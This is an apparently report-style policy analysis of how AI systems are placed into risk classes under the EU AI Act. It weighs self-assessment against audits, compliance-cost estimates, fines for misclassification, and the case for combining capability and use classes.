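| Task | Only by tracing where the output goes | Mostly the customer | Easily, if the description leaves out the recipient |
| Model capability | Yes, with access to the model | The developer | Less easily, though some thresholds are vague |
| System in its setting | Only with access to settings and records | Mostly the customer | Gradually, through many small answers |

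Classifications based on model capability are the easiest for outsiders to check. The AI Security Institute could run GPT-6 Astra on its own test network and compare the result with OpenAI's rating. But testers could still disagree about which targets are "well-protected" or what counts towards a training-compute threshold.

Classifying by task or by system takes account of more of the facts that determine harm, but most of those facts are inside the customer's organisation. An outsider can read a vendor's brochure for a tariff-code tool, but finding out whether an importer files the codes without review requires looking at the importer's records.

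Small changes in wording can make a tool sound safer in all three test tasks. A tool that "suggests" tariff codes sounds safer than one that "assigns" them, even if the broker accepts every suggestion. A bank can describe its software as "prioritising" alerts when analysts never review the alerts at the bottom of the list. A consent-form tool that "improves readability" may also determine which risks the form leaves out.

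Agreement between classifiers may depend more on the form of the question than on the unit being classified. It is easy to give a favourable answer to "Does the output materially influence the decision?", because nobody can measure influence by looking at the software. An auditor can answer "Can the tool release a payment before a person approves it?" by checking the bank's access settings. Canada's questionnaire contains both kinds of question. A scheme that classifies whole systems could therefore be fairly consistent if it relied mostly on questions about permissions, recipients and records, though someone would still have to judge how serious a mistake is.

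### The defence of self-assessment

The best argument for self-assessment is that regulators can't review every deployment before it starts. At two working days per use, one official working full-time would need about 22 years to review the 2,451 uses in the start-up study. That study covers only the products of 628 start-ups in one country, and leaves out larger companies, foreign vendors and anything organisations build for themselves. Many products would also change before an official reviewed them.

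The provider or its customer also knows more about the system than an official would. The appliedAI Institute's reviewers, who worked from public descriptions, could not classify one start-up in nine. A regulator could ask for the missing facts, but the company would still have to supply them. Many companies have reason to classify carefully, because a hospital or bank that buys a misclassified tool may stop buying from that vendor.

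These are good reasons to let companies assign the class first, but weaker reasons to leave their choice unchecked. The New York agency could have found more than one problem among 32 companies without approving every hiring tool in advance.

Random checks would take far less work than reviewing every exemption. Suppose providers register 10,000 exempted systems, and an authority requests the files for 200 of them, chosen at random. If it would overrule 20% of all the exemptions, it should find about 40 wrong ones in the sample, and it could estimate the true rate to within six percentage points. Two officials could classify each sampled system separately before comparing notes, which would also provide the missing evidence on whether classifiers agree.

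A sample from the register can't include systems that were never registered. To find those, the authority would have to sample buyers instead, for instance by asking 100 benefits offices which AI tools they use and what each tool does with an application.

Authorities could also publish their decisions. US customs officials have done this for decades with tariff rulings, which give other importers a precedent to follow. The closest equivalent for the EU's risk classes is a private collection, the appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risk Classification Database* (2024), which contains 641 systems but has no legal force. Published rulings wouldn't end the disagreements, since Zhang and colleagues found many borderline products in their audit despite the available customs rulings.

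## What a wrong classification costs under each scheme

Two people can read the same file and still classify a system differently. When the right class is uncertain, it helps to ask which mistake would have worse consequences and who would bear them.

### A rule for doubtful cases

Let C be the cost of the controls that come with a high class. Let L be the expected loss that those controls would avert if the deployment really is high-stakes, and let q be the chance that it is. The organisation pays C in any case but averts L only with probability q, so a high class pays when:

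q × L > C, or q > C ÷ L

Suppose controls for a hospital's consent-form tool cost €30,000 and would avert a €3 million loss if the tool is high-stakes. Classifying it as high-risk is then worth the cost if the chance that it is high-stakes exceeds 1%. The controls' expected benefit is €150,000 at a 5% chance and €15,000 at 0.5%.

A sensible rule can therefore produce a lot of waste. If 100 hospitals each face a 2% chance of a loss, they will spend €3 million on controls and avert about €6 million in losses. But 98 will have bought controls they didn't need, so a critic could truthfully say that 98% of the high classifications were wrong.

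Investigating before buying controls is often better. If there is a 2% chance that a tool is high-stakes, a hospital that adopts the controls immediately pays €30,000, and one that does nothing has an expected loss of €60,000. If a €2,000 assessment could reliably determine whether the tool is high-stakes, the average cost would fall to €2,600, because only 2% of hospitals would go on to buy the controls. Even if the assessment missed one in ten of the high-stakes tools, the average would be about €8,500.

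#### Where the rule is weakest

The rule treats a certain loss of €3 million and a one-in-1,000 chance of losing €3 billion as equally bad, but a small vendor may not. A vendor with €2 million in assets can't lose more than that, so the one-in-1,000 disaster costs it only €2,000 on average. It would save money by refusing the €30,000 controls even if it knew its product was high-stakes. Many people would also pay more than the average loss to avoid a catastrophe, which the formula doesn't allow for.

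Harm to outsiders causes a similar problem even when there is no disaster. If a bank bears a tenth of the loss from its own mistakes, its L is €300,000 and its threshold rises to 10%. For any chance between 1% and 10%, choosing the low class saves the bank money but leaves the bank and its customers worse off overall.

Estimates of q and L are also very uncertain. Suppose three experts put L at €100,000, €1 million and €20 million. The middle estimate gives a threshold of 3%, but the average, about €7 million, gives 0.4%. If the experts are equally credible, the average is the right one to use because the rule is based on expected loss. Murray and colleagues simulate many combinations of the estimates to handle such ranges. This also helps identify which estimate contributes most of the uncertainty and so is worth investigating further.

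### What high-risk compliance costs

The European Commission and its critics have disagreed about C since 2021. The Commission's original assessment of the AI Act put the cost of documentation and of providing information, only two of the costs involved, at about €8,000 per high-risk system, according to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025). *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021), produced for the Commission, gives a broader estimate, which DataGuidance's *EU* reports as 17% of total AI investment costs. For a system that cost €176,000 to build, that is about €30,000.

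The main dispute is about the cost of a quality management system, the written procedures a provider follows to keep its products compliant. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, included that cost when it warned in 2021 that a small business with one high-risk product might pay up to €400,000. Commission staff had left it out because they thought most AI companies already had such a system, according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021). An EU official quoted by Tech Monitor called the €400,000 figure false.

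CEPS (2021), the research institute that led the background study, then explained that a new quality management system would cost €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year for upkeep, but that only a company without one would pay the full amount. The think tank probably got its figure by adding a year's upkeep to the top of that range, which comes to €401,400. That estimate is reasonable for a start-up with no procedures at all but misleading for a maker of medical devices.

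Industry groups have since also published high figures. The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* cites a 2025 study by the German AI Association that puts the operating cost at €300,000 a year. The table shows how much the choice of estimate affects the decision rule if L is €3 million.

| Source of estimate | What it covers | Cost | A high class pays if q is above |
|---|---|---|---|
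| European Commission | Documentation and information for one system | About €8,000 | 0.3% |
| CEPS | Setting up a new quality management system | €193,000–330,000 | 6–11% |
| The Parliament Magazine | A year of certification and staff | €300,000 | 10% |
| Center for Data Innovation | A small business with one high-risk product | Up to €400,000 | 13% |

A quality management system serves the whole company, so some of these costs are shared across products. A vendor that spends €330,000 on its first high-risk product might later spread that cost over ten products, at €33,000 each. Wrongly classifying a product as high-risk therefore costs a company with one product much more. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council tried to reduce this difference by letting more small companies use simplified procedures and documentation, so the older figures may now be too high for those companies.

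Outside assessors charge extra. The certification company BSI (2025) lists €2,390 a day for assessing a quality management system, or €23,900 for ten days. But among the uses listed in Annex III, only biometric systems currently involve an outside assessor.

#### Estimates for the whole economy

The Commission estimated that providers would spend at most €100 million to €500 million a year on compliance, plus about €100 million on verification. The Center for Data Innovation predicted €10.9 billion a year by 2025, at least 18 times as much. It also counted high-risk AI by sector, describing sectors worth more than a third of the non-financial economy as high-risk, whereas the Commission assumed that 5–15% of AI applications would be. The Act lists particular uses, so counting by sector makes it look much broader than it is.

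The Commission's newer figures have problems too. In 2025 it estimated that costs would be 34% higher if companies had to comply without harmonised standards. In the underlying survey, 20% of respondents expected costs to rise by more than 80%, about 13% expected a rise of 50–80%, and about 27% a rise of 20–50%. The other 40% gave no figure. The average is 34% only if those respondents are counted as expecting no increase. Without them, it is about 57%. The percentages also fit a group of just 15 respondents, so neither average is reliable.

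All of these are forecasts. The high-risk duties haven't started, so nobody can yet measure what full compliance costs.

### Delays, abandoned tools and tired reviewers

A high risk class can also deprive an organisation of a tool's benefits. The Center for Data Innovation predicted that the Act would reduce investment in AI by almost 20%, but it made that forecast before the law existed. KI Bundesverband (2026), the German AI Association, quotes a mid-sized industrial company that spent "enormous resources" on compliance without improving its product. The association is a lobby group, and a complaint about spending isn't evidence that a company gave up a useful tool. Nobody seems to have counted the tools that were delayed or abandoned because of their risk class.

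The losses could still be large. If a language model really cut the 2,000 false alarms in the earlier bank example by 92%, a bank that postponed using it would flag 1,840 more innocent customers each time it screened everyone, and its analysts would spend about 307 extra hours clearing them. A high-risk classification meant to protect those customers would temporarily leave them worse off.

Over-classification can also weaken the checks on dangerous work. In the clinic example, a nurse spends 40 minutes a day checking 20 laboratory results and prevents 190 units of expected harm. Suppose the hospital puts all the assistant's tasks in a high-risk class, so she must also check 80 bookings in the same 40 minutes. If she then catches only 60% of the mistakes, she prevents about 121 units, and the added harm falls on patients whose laboratory results go astray.

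The 60% figure is invented, and nobody seems to have published a measurement of how reviewers' accuracy changes when a risk scheme flags more cases. But a hospital that classifies more work as high-risk should either add reviewers or expect them to read faster.

### Who pays for the mistake

When a rule classifies by sector and use, the deployments it under-classifies are typically harmful uses that nobody put on the list. The harm falls on patients when a consent form omits a risk, and on customers who lose an account because of a false sanctions match. The rule is more likely to over-classify a general assistant that its vendor advertised too broadly. The vendor pays for compliance first and then probably raises its prices, even for a clinic that uses the assistant only to book appointments.

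A role-based class is too low when a junior employee uses AI for senior work, as when a medical secretary drafts a surgeon's consent forms. Again the patient bears most of the harm. The class is too high for the routine parts of a senior job. A customs brokerage that reviews its AI-written emails as carefully as its declarations wastes staff time, which its clients pay for through their fees.

Tasks are misclassified mostly when the description omits who receives the output. If an importer files customs codes from a tool rated for internal estimates, it may owe a penalty, but the public loses tax revenue and a buyer may get an unchecked medicine. The opposite mistake mainly burdens the deployer, whose staff spend time checking estimates that nothing important depends on.

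Under capability classes, the harm from a wrong classification depends on which ability the developer misjudged. If tests miss a dangerous hacking ability, the victims may be people who have never used the model. A model too weak to meet any threshold can still do harm, for example by leaving risks out of consent forms. Over-classification does less harm per person but affects every customer of a powerful model, including those whose harmless work its safeguards interrupt.

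A system-level classification is most likely to be too low after someone changes a permission without updating the assessment. The bank may be fined, but the public is harmed if the money goes to a trafficker. A clinic that fully assesses a tool for ordering paper wastes its own time.

Companies notice most of the cost of over-classification because they pay for it, and they can complain to legislators. Patients and wrongly flagged customers may not know that a risk class contributed to their loss. This may be why the published estimates mostly cover the cost of compliance and include very little about the harm it prevents.

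### The three tasks compared

The table gives the likely class for each task, followed by whether it would be worse overall to classify the task too high ("over") or too low ("under"). The entries are judgements rather than measurements. They are based on the assumptions that the importer files the codes, the bank's tool makes the first comparison between customers and the list, and the hospital's tool selects which risks to disclose.

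| Unit | Tariff codes | Sanctions lists | Consent forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sector use (EU list) | Not high-risk. Over: every importer would pay for checks that few goods need | Not high-risk. Under: people wrongly refused an account get no extra protection | Usually not high-risk. Under: a patient may agree to an unwanted operation |
| Role | High for a broker, low for an importer's staff. Under: the importer's mistakes cost the public as much | Medium, like the analyst's job. Under: missed matches never reach the analyst | High for a surgeon, low for a secretary. Under: the patient gets the same form |
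| Task | Medium to high. Over: staff recheck codes that carry the same duty | High. Under: the bank pays a listed party | High. Under: nobody notices the missing risk |
| Model capability | Critical on GPT-6 Astra, none on a small model. Under: a hijacked agent could attack the importer's network | The same. Over: safeguards could halt the screening | The same. Under: a weak model omits more risks |
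| System in its setting | High if the tool files codes by itself, otherwise medium. Over: small importers pay for long assessments | High. Under: a missed match lets the payment through | High unless a surgeon lists the risks independently. Under: nobody can undo the operation |

For consent forms, classifying the risk too low is worse than classifying it too high, whatever the unit. The harm can be permanent, and it falls on somebody who didn't choose the tool. For tariff codes, the two errors are closer in severity because most mistakes cost only money. Medicines and other goods that need a permit are the exception, and an importer could give those a higher risk class without also raising the class for goods such as chairs.

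The over-classified sanctions tool is an unusual case because the extra safeguards could interrupt screening and let a listed customer through. C in the decision rule would then have to include the expected harm from that interruption as well as the price of the controls.

### EU penalties for a wrong class

The European Commission's *Article 80* reproduces the procedure for a provider that has wrongly used the Article 6(3) filter to exempt its system. It has these steps:

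1. A national authority that has sufficient reason to doubt the exemption evaluates the system against the filter's conditions and the Commission's guidelines.
2. If the authority finds that the system is high-risk, it orders the provider to meet the high-risk requirements and may set a deadline.
3. If people use the system in other countries too, the authority informs the Commission and the other member states.
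4. The provider corrects every copy that it has made available in the EU. If it misses the deadline, it faces a fine, and the authority can take provisional measures against the system.

A provider that misclassified its system to avoid the requirements faces a fine even if it corrects everything, while one that made an honest mistake faces no fine under this article if it meets the deadline. This gives providers a reason to cooperate, but the authority may find it hard to prove intent because so many of the definitions are open to argument.

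Article 80 covers only systems that providers have exempted through the filter. A vendor that claims its tool was never on the list hasn't used the filter, so an authority would presumably have to rely on its more general powers.

Article 99 caps fines for breaches of a provider's duties at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*. This cap seems to apply to misclassification. It is the higher of the two figures for large companies and the lower for small and medium-sized ones. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council extended the lower cap to "small mid-caps", companies slightly too big to count as medium-sized.

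The next table compares the maximum fines with a saving of €30,000 from avoiding controls. The last column shows the probability of detection at which the expected fine would equal that saving, assuming authorities always imposed the maximum.

| Company's annual turnover | Maximum fine | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|
| €5 million (small) | €150,000 | 20% |
| €100 million (small mid-cap) | €3 million | 1% |
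| €2 billion (large) | €60 million | 0.05% |

Before the amendment, the middle company's cap was €15 million. The lower caps protect small companies from ruin, but they also make it easier for a small vendor to risk a wrong classification. If it would otherwise have to spend at least €193,000 on a new quality management system, a €150,000 fine would be cheaper even if it were certain. The fine isn't the only deterrent, because the vendor would still have to comply once the authority found the mistake, and it might lose customers. Actual fines will often be below the cap, because authorities must consider the harm done, whether the provider acted intentionally, and whether it reported the problem itself.

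Giving an authority incorrect or misleading information about the system is a separate offence, for which a provider can face a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover. The lower figure again applies to smaller companies.

New York's experience with its hiring law suggests that detection matters more than the size of the cap. The EU's register of exempted systems is a cheap way to improve detection. The Commission wanted to abolish the duty to register these systems, and estimated that each entry takes two and a half hours and costs €100. It expected the change to affect at most 1,485 companies and save them up to €148,500 a year in total. By the decision rule, the register would be worth that much if it helped authorities prevent one €3 million loss every 20 years. The European Parliament and Council were probably right to keep the duty.

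### Combining two classes

One remedy is to give each deployment a capability class for its model and a use class for its purpose, then apply the stricter of the two. This doesn't help when both schemes misclassify a deployment in the same way.

In this example, there are 1,000 deployments, 20 of them high-stakes, with the same C of €30,000 and L of €3 million. Each scheme misses 20% of the high-stakes deployments and classifies 10% of the harmless ones as high-risk. The total cost includes the controls and the losses they would have averted.

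| Scheme | High-stakes deployments missed | Harmless ones in the high class | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One class | 4 | 98 | €15.4 million |
| Two classes with independent mistakes | 0.8 | 186 | €8.6 million |
| Two classes that miss the same deployments | 4 | 186 | €18.1 million |

Adding a second classification scheme nearly halves the loss from wrong classifications if the two schemes make independent mistakes, but it only adds false alarms if both miss the same deployments.

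Real schemes are somewhere in between. A capability class covers the retailer's planning tool that runs on GPT-6 Astra, which a use class would treat as harmless, while a hiring tool built on a weak model falls under a use class but no capability threshold. Neither kind of class covers a simple consent-form tool that runs on a small model, and neither would reflect a bank's decision to let its screening tool release payments. These gaps remain in the EU, which already has both kinds of class.

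#### Duplicate duties

The EU reduces false alarms by attaching different duties to each class, so a small shop doesn't take on high-risk duties just by using a powerful model to write product descriptions. This is better than applying the stricter class to everything, since a test for hacking ability wouldn't improve the descriptions.

A company responsible for both a model and a high-risk system built on it can still have overlapping duties, and may have to document risks and report incidents twice. It also faces two sets of fines, because the European Commission's *Article 101* describes a separate penalty for model providers of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But under Article 99, national authorities should take earlier fines for the same conduct into account.

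The 2026 amendments deal with part of the overlap. The Commission's AI Office now supervises both the model and the system when the same company or corporate group provides them. If OpenAI sold a hiring tool built on Astra, it would deal mainly with that office. If an independent vendor built the same tool on Astra, the vendor would answer to a national authority and OpenAI to the AI Office. Exceptions include regulated products such as medical devices and some systems that financial institutions provide, so the companies behind them may still face two supervisors.

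An independent vendor doesn't have to repeat all of the developer's tests either. The vendor and developer must agree in writing on the information and technical access that the vendor needs to comply. The vendor could then, for instance, use the developer's results on resistance to hidden instructions and spend its own money on testing whether the tool treats applicants fairly.

The capability class is probably the cheaper of the two to add. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023) estimated that the strictest model-level duties then under discussion would cost 0.07% to 1.34% of the total investment in a model. For a €100 million model, that is €70,000 to €1.34 million. Spread over 10,000 deployments, even the higher figure comes to €134 each, far less than the €8,000 the Commission estimated for documentation and information alone. The analysis used a draft of the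 Act, and the final duties differ, but they would have to cost many times more to reverse the comparison.

More of the duplication comes from product laws that cover the same system as the use class. A manufacturer of AI medical software may have to manage quality under both the medical device rules and the AI Act. The amendments let the manufacturer combine much of this work, and the Commission must specify by August 2027 which AI Act duties it will limit because a product law already gives equal protection. Until then, manufacturers can't be sure how much work they will have to do twice.

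#### Adding reversibility

Xavier proposes that public bodies classify each use by the type of risk, the sensitivity of the sector and whether a mistake is reversible. Stricter controls would apply automatically if the model gained a dangerous ability.

A public hospital's consent-form tool would probably get a high class under this scheme even on a small model, because the sector is sensitive and nobody can reverse an operation. The EU's two classes miss this tool. A customs office's internal estimate of next year's duties would get a low class, but the office would have to restrict the tool's access if it moved to a model like Astra. This scheme also adds less paperwork than two full assessments, since reversibility is one more question about a use the organisation is already describing.

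The scheme could still miss a change in permissions between reviews, so a bank that adopted it would also need to require a new assessment before anyone gave its tool a new permission.
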